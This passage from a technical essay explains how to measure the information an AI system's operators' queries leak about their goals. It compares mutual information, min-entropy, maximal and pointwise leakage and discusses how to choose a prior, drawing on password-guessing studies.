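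A label can even leak nothing. Suppose half of the operators with each purpose intend to sell the product and the other half intend to publish a paper about it, and this difference doesn't affect what they type. The label "to sell or to publish" then has zero leakage, although the full goal still leaks 1 bit. Low mutual information for a coarse label therefore doesn't show that a finer description of the goal leaks little, but if the full goal leaks little, so does every label that depends only on it.

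Grouping goals together loses no mutual information when all the goals in each group produce the same queries with the same probabilities, as in an equivalence class of reward functions. I(X;Y|T) is then zero. As with the melting-point bins, if a list already separates all the goals that operators express differently, dividing it further adds entropy but no mutual information.

### Splitting one purpose k ways

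The measures give different results when purpose A keeps probability 1/2 and purpose B is split into k sub-purposes, each with probability 1/(2k). The queries still reveal whether the operator has purpose A, but they don't distinguish between the sub-purposes of B.

| Sub-purposes of B (k) | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Share of entropy leaked | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
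|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 2.66 | 1.66 | 1 | 38% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 4.32 | 3.32 | 1 | 23% | 0.014 |

In the row for k = 10, purpose A contributes ½ · log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits, to the entropy. The ten sub-purposes contribute 10 · ¹⁄₂₀ · log₂ 20, or 2.16 bits, for a total of 2.66 bits. A medicine query leaves no uncertainty and an industrial query leaves log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so the average afterward is 1.66 bits and the query reduces the entropy by 1 bit on average. Before any query, the observer's best guess is purpose A, which is right half the time. Afterward, the observer is always right about medicine queries and right one time in ten about industrial queries, so the probability of a correct guess is 0.55. The min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.55/0.5), or 0.14 bits.

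For any k, the entropy before is 1 + ½ · log₂ k, the entropy after is ½ · log₂ k, and the min-entropy leakage is log₂(1 + 1/k). (Giving all k + 1 purposes equal probability would change the mutual information as well, which is a matter for the next section.)

The queries are equally informative in every row, as the mutual information column shows. But for half of the operators in the last row, the observer still doesn't know which of a hundred products they are making, and the column doesn't reflect this.

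By contrast, the share column shows that the proportion of information about operators' purposes that reaches the system falls from 100% in the first row to less than a quarter in the last. A developer could therefore get a reassuring percentage by writing a longer list, though the returns diminish, and bringing the share below 10% takes more than 262,144 sub-purposes. The entropy grows without limit as the list lengthens, even though anyone can guess the operator's purpose half the time before seeing a query. Alvim and colleagues warned in their 2019 paper that Shannon entropy can be arbitrarily high while one value of the secret remains very likely.

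The last column falls fastest. With a hundred sub-purposes, the system can tell with certainty whether each of its operators is making a medicine, but the chance that the observer's best guess is right rises only from 50% to 50.5%. That is 0.014 bits, which makes the system appear to learn practically nothing.

### Why a coarse goal can leak more than a fine one

By min-entropy leakage, the queries leak 1 bit about the coarse label but only 0.014 bits about the fine goal that determines it. Mutual information could never be higher for the label than for the goal. Min-entropy leakage obeys only part of the data-processing rule. Summarising the queries can't increase the leakage, because it can't improve the observer's guess, but summarising the secret can.

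This happens because changing the list changes the question the observer has to answer. Before any query, the best answer to both questions is "a medicine", which is right half the time. After an industrial query, two observers may know the same things about the operator, but the one who has to name the label is certain of it, while the one who has to name the product is right one time in a hundred.

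Which figure matters depends on what the observer would do with the guess. A rival dye manufacturer who needs to know the exact product gains little from these queries, while someone who needs to know only whether it is a medicine gains as much as possible. A gain function can represent either interest without any change to the list. If a guess scores 1 when it names the right label and 0 otherwise, the leakage is 1 bit for every k. If an exact guess scores 1 and a wrong product with the right label scores 1/2, the expected score with a hundred sub-purposes rises from 0.5 to 0.7525, and the leakage is 0.59 bits. This approach is more flexible, but the analyst has to decide how much a partly correct guess should score.

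*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how measuring leakage as a ratio can mislead. A system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one user's password. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, and the chance of guessing the password of at least one user, chosen by the observer, rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, so both leaks count as 10 bits, but the first chance increases by a negligible amount and the second by about 0.999. For the same reason, someone studying an AI system with 1,000 operators should say whether the secret is one operator's goal or the full set of 1,000.

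Taking differences doesn't solve the problem of granularity, however. In the k-way split, the chance of a correct guess rises by 1/(2k), which is 0.5 for one sub-purpose and 0.005 for a hundred.

Letting the observer keep guessing does help in this example. An observer who tries purposes in order of probability needs (k + 5)/4 guesses on average before seeing a query and (k + 3)/4 afterward. With a hundred sub-purposes, the averages are 26.25 and 25.75. The saving is half a guess for every k, because an observer who has seen the queries avoids one wasted guess of "medicine" for half of the operators. But the ratio of the two averages still approaches 1 as k grows, so a developer who reported the saving as a percentage would again see it shrink as the list got longer.

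### Covering every attribute at once

Another response is to look for a figure that holds however anyone divides up goals. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines such a figure for cases where a system's designer doesn't know what the observer is after. One of its examples is a remote login program that sends each keystroke as soon as the user types it. An eavesdropper sees only the timing of the packets but wants the password, and the relation between the two is too complicated for the designer to write down.

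Let U be any attribute with a finite number of values that depends on the output Y only through X. "Attribute" has a broad meaning here. X may determine U completely, as a product determines its label, or X may determine only the probabilities of U's values, as when half of the chemists making a certain painkiller want to sell it. Maximal leakage is the largest min-entropy leakage about any such attribute:

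L(X→Y) = max over U of log₂( V(U|Y) / V(U) )

If the maximal leakage is L bits, no observation can multiply the average chance of guessing any attribute by more than 2ᴸ. Issa and colleagues also show that this chance can't rise by more than 1 − 2⁻ᴸ. So with a maximal leakage of 1 bit, an observer's chance of guessing an operator's disease target, employer or business plan from the queries can at most double, and can't rise by more than 50 percentage points.

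An infinite number of attributes satisfy the definition, and even if X has only two values there is no limit on how many values U might need. Yet the answer has a simple closed form. Take the largest entry in each column of the channel, counting only values of X with positive probability, and add them up:

L(X→Y) = log₂ Σ max p(y|x), summed over the outputs y

To prove that no attribute can do better, we first write the probability that U has the value u and the output is y as Σ p(x) · p(u|x) · p(y|x), summed over x. Replacing p(y|x) in every term with the largest entry in column y cannot decrease the sum, which becomes that entry times the probability of u. The probability of u is at most V(U), so each output adds at most V(U) times the largest entry in its column to the chance of a correct guess. Adding up the outputs and dividing by V(U) gives the formula as an upper bound.

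In the k-way split, the channel has a column for medicine queries and a column for industrial queries, and the largest entry in each is 1. The maximal leakage is therefore log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit for every k. Splitting B only adds identical rows to the table, which don't change the largest entry in either column. Maximal leakage also satisfies the rule that min-entropy leakage violates. A coarser secret can't leak more than a finer one, because every attribute of the coarse label is also an attribute of the fine goal.

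### The attribute that leaks the most

Issa and colleagues construct an attribute U that reaches the limit, using a method they call shattering. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) calls the result the maximally revealing attribute. Shattering leaves the least likely value of X whole and divides every other value into pieces of that same probability, with a smaller piece left over where the division isn't exact. U specifies which piece occurs.

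Suppose B keeps its hundred sub-purposes at probability 1/200 each, and purpose A is also divided into a hundred equally likely sub-purposes. These could be a hundred diseases that the medicine might treat, all producing the same queries. There are now 200 equally likely sub-purposes. A query shows which hundred contains the right one, so the chance of guessing it rises from 1/200 to 1/100 and the leakage is 1 bit. The 0.014 bits in the table resulted from dividing one purpose finely and leaving the other whole.

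Shattering also explains why the attribute must be allowed some randomness. Suppose 90% of operators want a medicine and 10% an industrial use, and each purpose produces its own typical queries three times in four. Even after an industrial-looking query, there is a 75% chance that the operator wants a medicine, so the observer guesses "medicine" whatever the operator types. The min-entropy leakage is therefore zero, both for the purpose and for anything the purpose determines. Now suppose the medicines are divided into nine equally likely diseases, so that all ten pieces have probability 1/10. After a query the observer is right 15% of the time instead of 10%, so the leakage is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. The closed form gives the same number, since the largest entries for the two kinds of query are both 3/4 and sum to 1.5.

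The number would also be 0.58 if the operators were evenly divided, because maximal leakage depends on the prior only through its support, the set of values with positive probability. Security researchers had derived the same formula by keeping X as the secret and asking which prior makes the min-entropy leakage largest. The uniform prior always does, and they call the resulting maximum the min-capacity of the channel. Alvim and colleagues showed in 2014 that the min-capacity also limits what an observer can learn about a different secret that is correlated with X.

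*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) gives an exact formula for that limit. The proof represents the values of X as segments of a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability. It then cuts the line into 2ⁿ equal slices and treats the slice as the new secret. As n grows, each segment eventually contains at least one whole slice, and the min-entropy leakage about the slices approaches the formula. Maximal leakage is thus the limit of min-entropy leakage as the secret is divided into ever finer, equally likely pieces.

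Issa and colleagues also proved that the figure stays the same if the observer chooses which attribute to guess after seeing the output, has several guesses, needs only to come close, or wants to maximise any gain function. It changes if the score is the expected number of guesses. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2024) again takes the worst attribute, but measures how far the output reduces that number. It gives a formula for a secret with two equally likely values that the output either reveals or hides completely. If half of the molecule designer's queries reveal the purpose and the other half fit both purposes equally well, maximal leakage is 0.58 bits and the guesswork version is 0.42. Kurri and colleagues found no general formula for other channels, so someone who cares about repeated guessing may have to accept a bound.

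A more basic objection is that the worst attribute may not exist, or may be one that nobody cares about. For example, there might not be nine equally likely diseases with identical queries. Maximal leakage is then an overestimate, which is acceptable in a safety assurance but less so when a developer is comparing two designs.

### Rare goals

Because maximal leakage ignores probabilities, the list of goals also matters more in one respect. In the version of the molecule designer where queries reveal the purpose completely, adding a third purpose with its own queries, held by one operator in a million, raises the mutual information by about 0.00002 bits. It raises the maximal leakage from log₂ 2 to log₂ 3, or from 1 bit to 1.58. Whether an analyst lists poisons as a purpose therefore affects the maximal leakage far more than the number of poisoners does.

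Rare goals make maximal leakage hard to estimate from logs. Issa and colleagues show that estimation is feasible only if the analyst knows a lower bound on the probability of every value. The number of samples required grows without limit as that bound approaches zero. It is hard to see how an analyst could establish such a bound for human goals, since there is always someone with a more unusual goal.

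Leakage depends even more on the list when the measure doesn't use probabilities. *Measuring Information Leakage in Non-stochastic Brute-Force Guessing* (2021) defines leakage by comparing the number of possible values of the secret before and after the output. In the last row of the table there are 101 possible purposes. A medicine query leaves one of them, a ratio of 101, and an industrial query leaves 100, a ratio of 1.01. Without the split, both ratios would be 2.

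### Taking the query text as the secret

An analyst can avoid listing goals by letting X be the text of the query and Y whatever part of it the AI system receives. A purpose counts as an attribute U as long as it affects Y only through the query. The maximal leakage from X to Y is then an upper limit on the leakage about every such purpose, however finely purposes are divided. Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, so it limits that too.

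If the system reads the whole query, however, Y equals X and the maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible queries. For the 1,024 queries of the earlier example, this is 10 bits. Because no probability can exceed 1, a 10-bit limit does not restrict guesses about any purpose that the observer could already guess more than one time in 1,024. The limit is far weaker for natural language, where queries of twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000, in any order, give about 266 bits. That is too high to restrict guesses about any purpose on a sensible list.

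The entropy of the queries, which was the earlier limit on mutual information, can be much lower than the maximal leakage. If one of the 1,024 queries accounts for 99% of the traffic and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.18 bits, while the maximal leakage is still 10 bits.

The bound becomes useful when something restricts what reaches the AI system. If operators have to choose from a menu of 64 standard requests, each request leaks at most 6 bits about any purpose. A developer could lower this limit by adding noise or by merging requests, and Issa and colleagues found that merging generally does better by this measure. For example, replacing a request with a random one from the menu half of the time lowers the limit from 6 bits to 5.02. Merging the 64 requests into 32 pairs lowers it to 5, and every operator still gets an answer to something close to their question.

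Leakage adds up over repeated requests, so a thousand choices from the menu could leak up to 6,000 bits. Mestel's main result is that in a deterministic system with finite memory, the worst-case leakage grows either in proportion to the length of the interaction or only with its logarithm, and that an efficient algorithm can determine which. The menu's leakage grows in proportion. A system with logarithmic growth might show candidate molecules one by one and let the operator only ask for another or stop for good. After 1,000 rounds there are 1,001 possible histories, so the total leakage is at most 10 bits, which is a very strong guarantee, though few chemists would want to work that way.

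The calculation also assumes that a purpose affects the output only through the query. If the system receives an account name, an uploaded file or the time of day as well, the purpose may affect the output in ways the calculation leaves out. The analyst can include those things in X, which raises the limit, or use the conditional version of the measure that Issa and colleagues define for an observer who already has side information. That version compares the chance of guessing an attribute from the account name and the query with the chance of guessing it from the account name alone.

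A developer might instead try to filter the queries so that the system receives only what the task requires. Stadler and colleagues studied this approach in machine learning, where users send a service a processed version of their data rather than the data itself. They proved that if the processed version helps to predict the task label, it also leaks at least as much about some other attribute, even to an observer who already knows the label. The proof assumes that no input rules out any label, which is realistic when labels are noisy or subjective. If the data determines the label, the user can send only the label, and nothing leaks beyond what the label reveals.

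The guaranteed attribute could be an artificial one produced by shattering, but Stadler and colleagues also tested ordinary attributes. They trained a network on photographs of faces to predict one of twelve attributes, such as whether the person is smiling, and then tried to infer the others from the network's last layer. For every task, the observer gained more about at least one other attribute, beyond what the label revealed, than the network gained on its own task. When they trained the network to hide the attribute that leaked most, leakage about another one increased. Photographs aren't queries, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a developer could protect human purposes by listing sensitive ones and removing them one at a time.

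### Leakage from a single query

Maximal leakage averages over outputs, so a very revealing query can hide behind many dull ones. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, take the worst attribute separately for each output y:

ℓ(X→y) = log₂ max p(x|y) / p(x), over the values x

In one example, two channels for a secret with three equally likely values both have a maximal leakage of 1 bit. In the first channel, every output leaks exactly 1 bit. In the second, the three outputs leak 1, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. The output that leaks 1.58 bits occurs one time in six and reveals the secret completely. For both channels, the maximal leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the probability-weighted average of 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of bits an output leaks.

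Pointwise leakage can differ greatly from maximal leakage when the secret is a human purpose. If 90% of the molecule designer's operators want a medicine and the queries reveal the purpose, a medicine query leaks 0.15 bits and an industrial query leaks 3.32 bits. A developer who reports the maximal leakage of 1 bit overstates the exposure of most operators and badly understates that of the rest. Splitting the industrial uses into a hundred indistinguishable products changes neither pointwise figure, because the split divides p(x|y) and p(x) by the same number.

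A promise that allows some exceptions, such as that at least 90% of outputs leak no more than 0.15 bits, can fail when an observer merely relabels the outputs. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) gives an example in which the secret has four equally likely values. An output leaks 0.15 bits with probability 0.9 and 2 bits, the most that any system could leak about that secret, with probability 0.1. The promise holds for the original outputs, but an observer can relabel a tiny random fraction of the harmless outputs as revealing ones. The revealing label then occurs slightly more than 10% of the time and still leaks almost 2 bits, so the promise fails although the observer has learned nothing new.

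Unlike maximal leakage, the pointwise version depends on the whole prior. If only one operator in a hundred had an industrial purpose, the same industrial query would leak 6.64 bits instead of 3.32.

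## Where the prior over goals comes from

Once an analyst has a list of goals, they must assign each one a probability. They can treat every goal as equally likely, favour goals with short descriptions, count how often people in some population have each goal, or use the observer's existing beliefs. There are good arguments for all four methods, but they can give very different leakage figures for the same queries.

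### Equal probability for every listed goal

When nobody has any data, the usual choice is to give every possibility the same probability. This follows the principle of indifference, which says that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should treat them as equally likely. The uniform prior also has the highest entropy of any prior over a finite list of possibilities, so people often defend it as the choice that assumes least. It is exactly right when a known procedure picks the secret uniformly at random, as when a bank generates PINs by computer.

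People don't pick at random, however. Bonneau (2012), in *Guessing human-chosen secrets*, estimated how often a thief with a stolen wallet could guess the PIN of a payment card in it. If banks assigned PINs at random, the thief would succeed with fewer than one wallet in 1,200. Because customers choose their own PINs, and nearly all carry something that shows their date of birth, a competent thief succeeds with one wallet in 11 to 18.

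A uniform prior depends on the number of possible values. There are exactly 10,000 four-digit PINs, but the analyst chooses how many goals to distinguish. In the k-way split, purpose A kept its probability of 1/2 while the analyst divided purpose B into k sub-purposes. Suppose the analyst instead follows the principle of indifference and gives each of the k + 1 purposes a probability of 1/(k + 1). The queries still reveal only whether the operator has purpose A.

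| Sub-purposes of B (k) | Probability of A | Entropy before (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.58 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 3.46 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 6.66 | 0.08 | 1 |

The mutual information here is the entropy of whether the operator has purpose A. For k = 10 it is ¹⁄₁₁ · log₂ 11 + ¹⁰⁄₁₁ · log₂ (11/10), or 0.44 bits. It falls as k grows because the answer becomes more predictable. The min-entropy leakage doesn't change, because the chance of a correct guess always doubles. Before the query, any guess is right with probability 1/(k + 1). Afterward, the observer can guess a different purpose for each of the two kinds of query, which raises the probability to 2/(k + 1).

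With A fixed at 1/2, mutual information stayed at 1 bit for every k, while min-entropy leakage fell to 0.014 bits at k = 100. Under a uniform prior, mutual information falls as k grows and min-entropy leakage stays constant. A longer list made only the exact product harder to guess under the fixed prior, but under the uniform prior it also lowers the assumed share of operators making medicines. An analyst who splits the industrial uses into a hundred products has assumed without evidence that 99% of operators are making something industrial. A developer who wants a small leakage figure can therefore get one under either prior by using a long list and choosing the measure that falls as the list grows.

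Philosophers have made this objection to the principle of indifference for well over a century. John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its name in 1921, used the example of a book of unknown colour. If we have no more reason to think it red than not red, "red" gets probability 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to "black" and 1/2 to "blue", which is impossible because the book can't be more than one of these colours.

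Quantities have the same problem. Suppose we know only that a chemist wants each tablet to contain a specific dose of a drug, somewhere between 1 and 3 milligrams. If every dose in that range is equally likely, the chance that the target is below 2 milligrams is 1/2. But we could also describe the goal as the number of tablets to make from a gram of the drug, which is between 333 and 1,000. If every number in that range is equally likely, the chance that the target is below 2 milligrams (more than 500 tablets) is 3/4. A query that reveals whether the target is below 2 milligrams leaks 1 bit under the first description and 0.81 bits under the second.

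Keynes's remedy was to apply the principle only to alternatives that we can't divide into further alternatives of the same kind. This works for the faces of a die but doesn't help much with goals, because "an industrial use" divides into dyes and lubricants, dyes divide into those for cotton and those for wool, and the analyst has no rule for when to stop dividing.

### Simplicity of description

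Another way to choose a prior without data is to give more probability to goals that are simpler to describe:

p(x) ∝ 2^(−L(x))

where L(x) is the length in bits of the shortest description of x in some chosen language. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on this idea, with computer programs as the descriptions. It has a real advantage for goals, because the list can be infinite. As long as no complete description is also the beginning of another, the terms 2^(−L) add up to at most 1. Every goal that the language can express therefore gets some probability, including goals that nobody has thought of yet.

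But the analyst has to choose the language. Suppose one language encodes "medicine" as 0, "dye" as 10 and "lubricant" as 11. The probabilities are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A dye manufacturer might prefer a language that encodes "dye" as 0 and "medicine" as 10, which lowers the probability of medicine to 1/4. If the queries reveal only whether the product is a medicine, they leak 1 bit with the first language and 0.81 bits with the second.

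The choice of language also determines whether the k-way split changes the probability of purpose A. In the first language, every industrial product has a code that begins with 1, so adding more products only lengthens those codes. Purpose A keeps its probability of 1/2, as it did with the fixed prior. A language that gives every purpose a code of the same length produces the uniform prior again.

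Supporters of simplicity priors reply that the choice of programming language stops mattering once there is enough evidence. A translator of some fixed length, c bits, can convert programs from one general-purpose language to another, so the choice changes the weight of any goal by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. This bound is useful for predicting a very long sequence, but less so for a secret of one or two bits and a handful of queries, since even a 10-bit translator allows a factor of 1,024.

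It is also doubtful that people's goals tend to be simple in the sense that a short program could describe them. One reason is Armstrong and Mindermann's result that absurd explanations of behaviour can be among the shortest. Measuring simplicity by the length of an English description probably works better, but partly because people give short names to things they often talk about. To that extent, a prior that favours goals with short English descriptions is a rough substitute for counting how common each goal is.

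### Frequencies in a population

If 70% of the molecule designer's operators are making medicines, then 0.7 is the right probability that an operator is making medicines when we know nothing else about them. Splitting the industrial uses into a hundred products doesn't change that probability. This makes observed frequencies the most attractive source of a prior. A later section covers the measured shares of different uses of AI. But the frequencies are hard to estimate, and among secrets that people choose, passwords are the best-studied example of this problem.

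In May 2011 Bonneau recorded the password choices of 69.3 million Yahoo! users over 48 hours. The collection server combined each password with a secret random number, which it was to delete before releasing the data, and passed the result through a one-way function. Nobody could then recover the passwords, but identical passwords still gave identical outputs, so Bonneau could count how often each one occurred.

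Even in a sample of 69.3 million users, 42.5% of the entries were passwords that appeared only once. If the users arrived in random order, the chance that the last one brought a new password equals this share. So the next user would have had a roughly 42% chance of using a password that nobody in the sample had used.

Some properties of the distribution are much easier to estimate than others. The most common password accounted for about 1.08% of users. Bonneau calculated that a sample of 10,000 users would give its guessing difficulty to within about 0.15 bits, and a sample of 1,000 to within about half a bit. The estimate of Shannon entropy, by contrast, kept rising as the sample grew. A sample misses many rare passwords, and since the estimated probabilities must still add up to 1, the passwords in the sample are given too much probability. Entropy computed from simple counts also can't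 exceed the logarithm of the sample size, so the estimate from a log of 1,000 operators can't exceed 9.97 bits, however varied their goals are.

This affects the two leakage measures differently. Suppose a system reveals every password completely. Its min-entropy leakage is log₂(1/0.0108), or 6.5 bits, which an analyst could estimate well from a few thousand users. Its mutual information equals the entropy of the passwords, which 69 million users were not enough to determine. The same will be true of goals if the list of goals is so detailed that many operators have a goal no one else shares. If the queries reveal only a coarse label, such as whether the product is a medicine, a modest sample is enough for both measures.

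Better statistics can correct part of the error. During their wartime codebreaking, Alan Turing and Irving Good developed a method that lowers the estimated probability of rare values and assigns the difference to values not yet seen. Bonneau applied a version of it to 32.6 million passwords leaked from RockYou, a games website. The estimate for "123456", which occurred 290,729 times, barely changed, while the estimate for each password seen once fell to about 22% of its original value. For human goals, an analyst could use this method to estimate how much probability to give the catch-all, but not to identify the missing goals or estimate how probable each one is. Bonneau also cites a theorem by Paul Valiant that no method can reliably use a property like entropy to distinguish two distributions that differ only in values too rare to expect in the sample.

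The sample may also come from a different population than the one being analyzed. Bonneau tested how well the 1,000 most common passwords of one language group worked against another group's accounts. French speakers' own list would open 10.0% of their accounts, while the Vietnamese speakers' list would open only 2.1% of them. This was the largest loss among the eleven language groups, but a single worldwide list did fairly well against all of them. The differences can be larger when the purpose of the secret changes. In a set of iPhone codes, 0000 made up 2.56%, but among four-digit codes from the RockYou data it made up 0.11%. An analyst who takes a prior from users of a general chatbot and applies it to professional chemists should expect errors of this kind.

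A further problem with goals is that people may not report what the analyst wants to count. In Bonneau's study of answers to security questions, the most common answer in English to "What is your mother's maiden name?" was "unknown", and more than 7% of Portuguese speakers asked for their pet's name answered "dog".

If the analyst infers goals from queries instead, the prior depends on the channel the analyst assumes. Suppose 60% of the molecule designer's queries look like medicine queries. Two assumptions fit these logs equally well. If operators always send queries typical of their own purpose, then 60% of them want medicines and the leakage is 0.97 bits. If they do so only three times in four, and otherwise send queries typical of the other purpose, then 70% want medicines, because 0.7 · ¾ + 0.3 · ¼ = 0.6, and the leakage is 0.16 bits.

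### The average user and the known user

Even a perfectly estimated population prior is an average that can hide how predictable each person is. In their 2017 paper on passwords, Alvim and colleagues therefore replace the single prior with a hyper-distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions. Each inner distribution is a strategy, which gives the probability that a particular user picks each secret. The outer distribution, which they call the environment, gives the probability of meeting each strategy.

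Their smallest example has two possible secrets and two environments. In the first environment, half of the users always choose the first secret and the other half always choose the second. In the second environment, every user chooses each secret with probability 1/2. The average prior is therefore 1/2 for each secret in both environments. But an observer who learns the user's strategy can guess the secret correctly every time in the first environment, and only half of the time in the second.

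Now suppose the possible secrets are a medicine and an industrial use, and the queries fully reveal the purpose. The operators might be specialist firms that always make the same kind of product, or contract laboratories that are equally likely to take either kind of job.

| | Specialist firms | Contract laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Average prior | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Chance of guessing before the query, account unknown | 1/2 | 1/2 |
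| Chance of guessing before the query, account known | 1 | 1/2 |
| Leakage from the query, account unknown | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Leakage from the query, account known | 0 bits | 1 bit |

If the system can recognise accounts and knows their habits, a specialist's query leaks nothing, because the system already knows the specialist's goal. A developer who used the population prior would miss the difference between specialists and contract laboratories, and would report 1 bit for both. Alvim and colleagues call the specialists' situation security by aggregation, since the secret is safe only while the observer can't tell who is asking. The contract laboratories have security by strategy, which remains even when the observer can tell who is asking.

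Real operators are probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of the accounts want a medicine nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten, and each purpose produces its typical queries three times in four. The account name alone leaks 0.53 bits about the current purpose. The query then adds only 0.07 bits, compared with 0.19 for an observer who can't see the account. The query never changes the best guess, because even after one typical of the other purpose, the account's usual purpose is still 75% likely. The 0.07 bits correctly measures what the query adds, but an observer who knows each account's usual purpose would still guess the current one correctly 90% of the time.

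An observer may know something about a user without knowing their exact strategy. Alvim and colleagues measured how much this helps in guessing passwords, using about 350,000 RockYou passwords that contain a plausible birth year. With only the overall frequencies, the best single guess is right about 0.026% of the time. Knowing the user's birth year raises this to 0.58%, a gain of 4.45 bits. Knowing the user's gender, which they assigned at random, added 0.016 bits. The birth-year gain is probably exaggerated, since they took each birth year from the password itself. But knowing an operator's employer or profession could easily help an observer guess their goal in a similar way, and many systems will have that information.

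Alvim and colleagues prove that two levels are enough to measure how vulnerable the secret is. If the environment is also uncertain, the analyst could add a distribution over environments, and further levels above that, but the resulting model always has an equivalent two-level version.

### What the observer believes

*Modeling, Quantifying, and Limiting Adversary Knowledge* (Mardziel, 2015) points out that the prior in the usual formulas represents both the observer's belief before seeing the output and the population over which the analyst averages the result. These distributions differ if the observer is wrong about the population.

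There is a good case for using the observer's belief as the prior, since what an observer concludes from a query depends on what it believed before. But uncertainty is then a bad measure of learning. Suppose the molecule designer assigns 99% probability to an operator wanting a medicine and 1% to an industrial use, which is the operator's actual purpose. The operator sends a query that is three times as likely if the purpose is industrial than if it is medical. By Bayes' theorem, the designer's probability for an industrial use rises from 1% to 2.9%. Its belief is now closer to the truth but less certain. The entropy has risen from 0.08 to 0.19 bits, so a measure based on uncertainty would put the leakage at −0.11 bits.

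Clarkson, Myers and Schneider proposed measuring accuracy instead. As Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone (2016), in *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information*, describe the method, the analyst measures how far the observer's belief is from the actual value of the secret, before and after the output. The flow of information is the reduction in that distance. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution p with an assumed distribution b:

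D(p‖b) = Σ p(x) · log₂( p(x)/b(x) ), summed over the values x

Since the actual value has probability 1, only one term remains, log₂(1/b(x)). The flow for a secret x and an output y is therefore

flow = log₂( b(x|y) / b(x) )

In the example, this is log₂(0.0294/0.01), or 1.56 bits. The measure is negative when an output is misleading. If an operator who wanted a medicine had sent the same query, the system's belief in the truth would have fallen from 99% to 97%, a flow of −0.03 bits.

 

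The objection to this measure is that it can exceed the size of the secret. Storing which of two purposes an operator has takes only one bit, yet the flow in the example was 1.56 bits, and it would have been 6.64 bits if the query had revealed the purpose completely. Haj Hussein (2012), in *A Precise Information Flow Measure from Imprecise Probabilities*, calls such results counter-intuitive and objects that they don't show how much an attacker would have to search to find the secret.

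Haj Hussein fixes this by replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. It is symmetric and always finite, and in the version Haj Hussein uses, it never exceeds 2. In the example, the distance between the system's belief and the truth falls from 1.92 to 1.81 after the query. Haj Hussein's flow measure, which is based on this divergence, stays within the size of the secret.

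The original measure seems fine for tracking how an observer's opinion changes, but a bounded measure is better for finding how many possibilities remain. With n possible values, the flow can exceed log₂ n only if the observer gave the truth less than an equal share of the probability. The excess shows how wrong the observer was, and correcting a confident mistake is a large change in belief. Mardziel counts a similar sensitivity as an advantage of the measure. Suppose a program checks a guess at someone's birthday, with all 365 days equally likely. A correct guess conveys 8.5 bits and a wrong one 0.004, whereas a tool that measures the program's capacity would report 1 bit for both.

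The problem is more serious when the observer gives the truth zero probability. The distance is then infinite, and Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability of zero. Hamadou and colleagues give the example of a secret number from 0 to 3, where the output reveals only whether it is in the lower or upper half. An observer convinced that the number is odd will guess 1 for the lower half and 3 for the upper. If the number is even, the guess is always wrong, and the observer can't detect the mistake from the output because each half contains an odd number.

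Hamadou and colleagues propose a measure called belief-vulnerability, which is how often an observer is right when they pick the value that seems most probable according to their own belief. Suppose the molecule designer's operators are evenly divided between the two purposes, but the system assigns 99% probability to a medicine before each query. If queries are typical of the operator's purpose three times in four, the system guesses "a medicine" whatever the operator types, so it is right half of the time both before and after the query. An observer with the correct prior would have improved from 1/2 to 3/4.

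Haj Hussein also changes how the observer represents ignorance. In Dempster–Shafer theory, an observer can assign belief to a set of values without dividing it among them. An observer who knows nothing about the operator's purpose puts all the belief on the full set of listed purposes and none on any smaller set. Splitting the industrial uses into a hundred products doesn't change this, so the theory avoids the objection to the principle of indifference. But an observer who has to make a single guess must still divide the belief. Haj Hussein also assumes that the list is complete, so the analysis still misses any goal that isn't on it.

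To use any belief-based measure, the analyst has to find out what the observer believes. For personal data, Mardziel suggests starting from public statistics such as a census. An analyst who doubts the estimate can keep a set of possible beliefs and allow a query only if the risk is acceptable under all of them. This is feasible when the observer is a company or a person, but harder when it is an AI system that has never had access to census data.

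### When the observer knows little about people

Knowing how people behave helps an observer a lot. A thief without this knowledge could only guess PINs at random, so they would do no better than against PINs assigned by a bank and would succeed with fewer than one wallet in 1,200. The competent thief succeeds with at least one in 18, a difference of about 6 bits, though some of that comes from the date of birth in the wallet. So a developer who keeps information about people out of the training data has probably made the system worse at guessing its operators' purposes.

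Leakage computed with the population prior describes an ideal observer who knows the operators as a group. If the actual system lacks that knowledge, the result may overstate how well it can guess and understate how much its belief changes. For example, if 90% of operators want medicines and the queries reveal the purpose, a medicine query conveys 0.15 bits to an observer who knows that percentage. The same query conveys 6.66 bits to an observer who knows less and starts with equal probabilities for 101 purposes.

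A molecule designer trained only on chemistry may have no probabilities for purposes. It may represent structures, properties and which queries tend to follow one another, without representing anyone with a purpose. Giving it a uniform prior would attribute to it a belief it doesn't have. Dempster–Shafer theory has the same problem, because it can represent complete ignorance only over a specified list of possible purposes.

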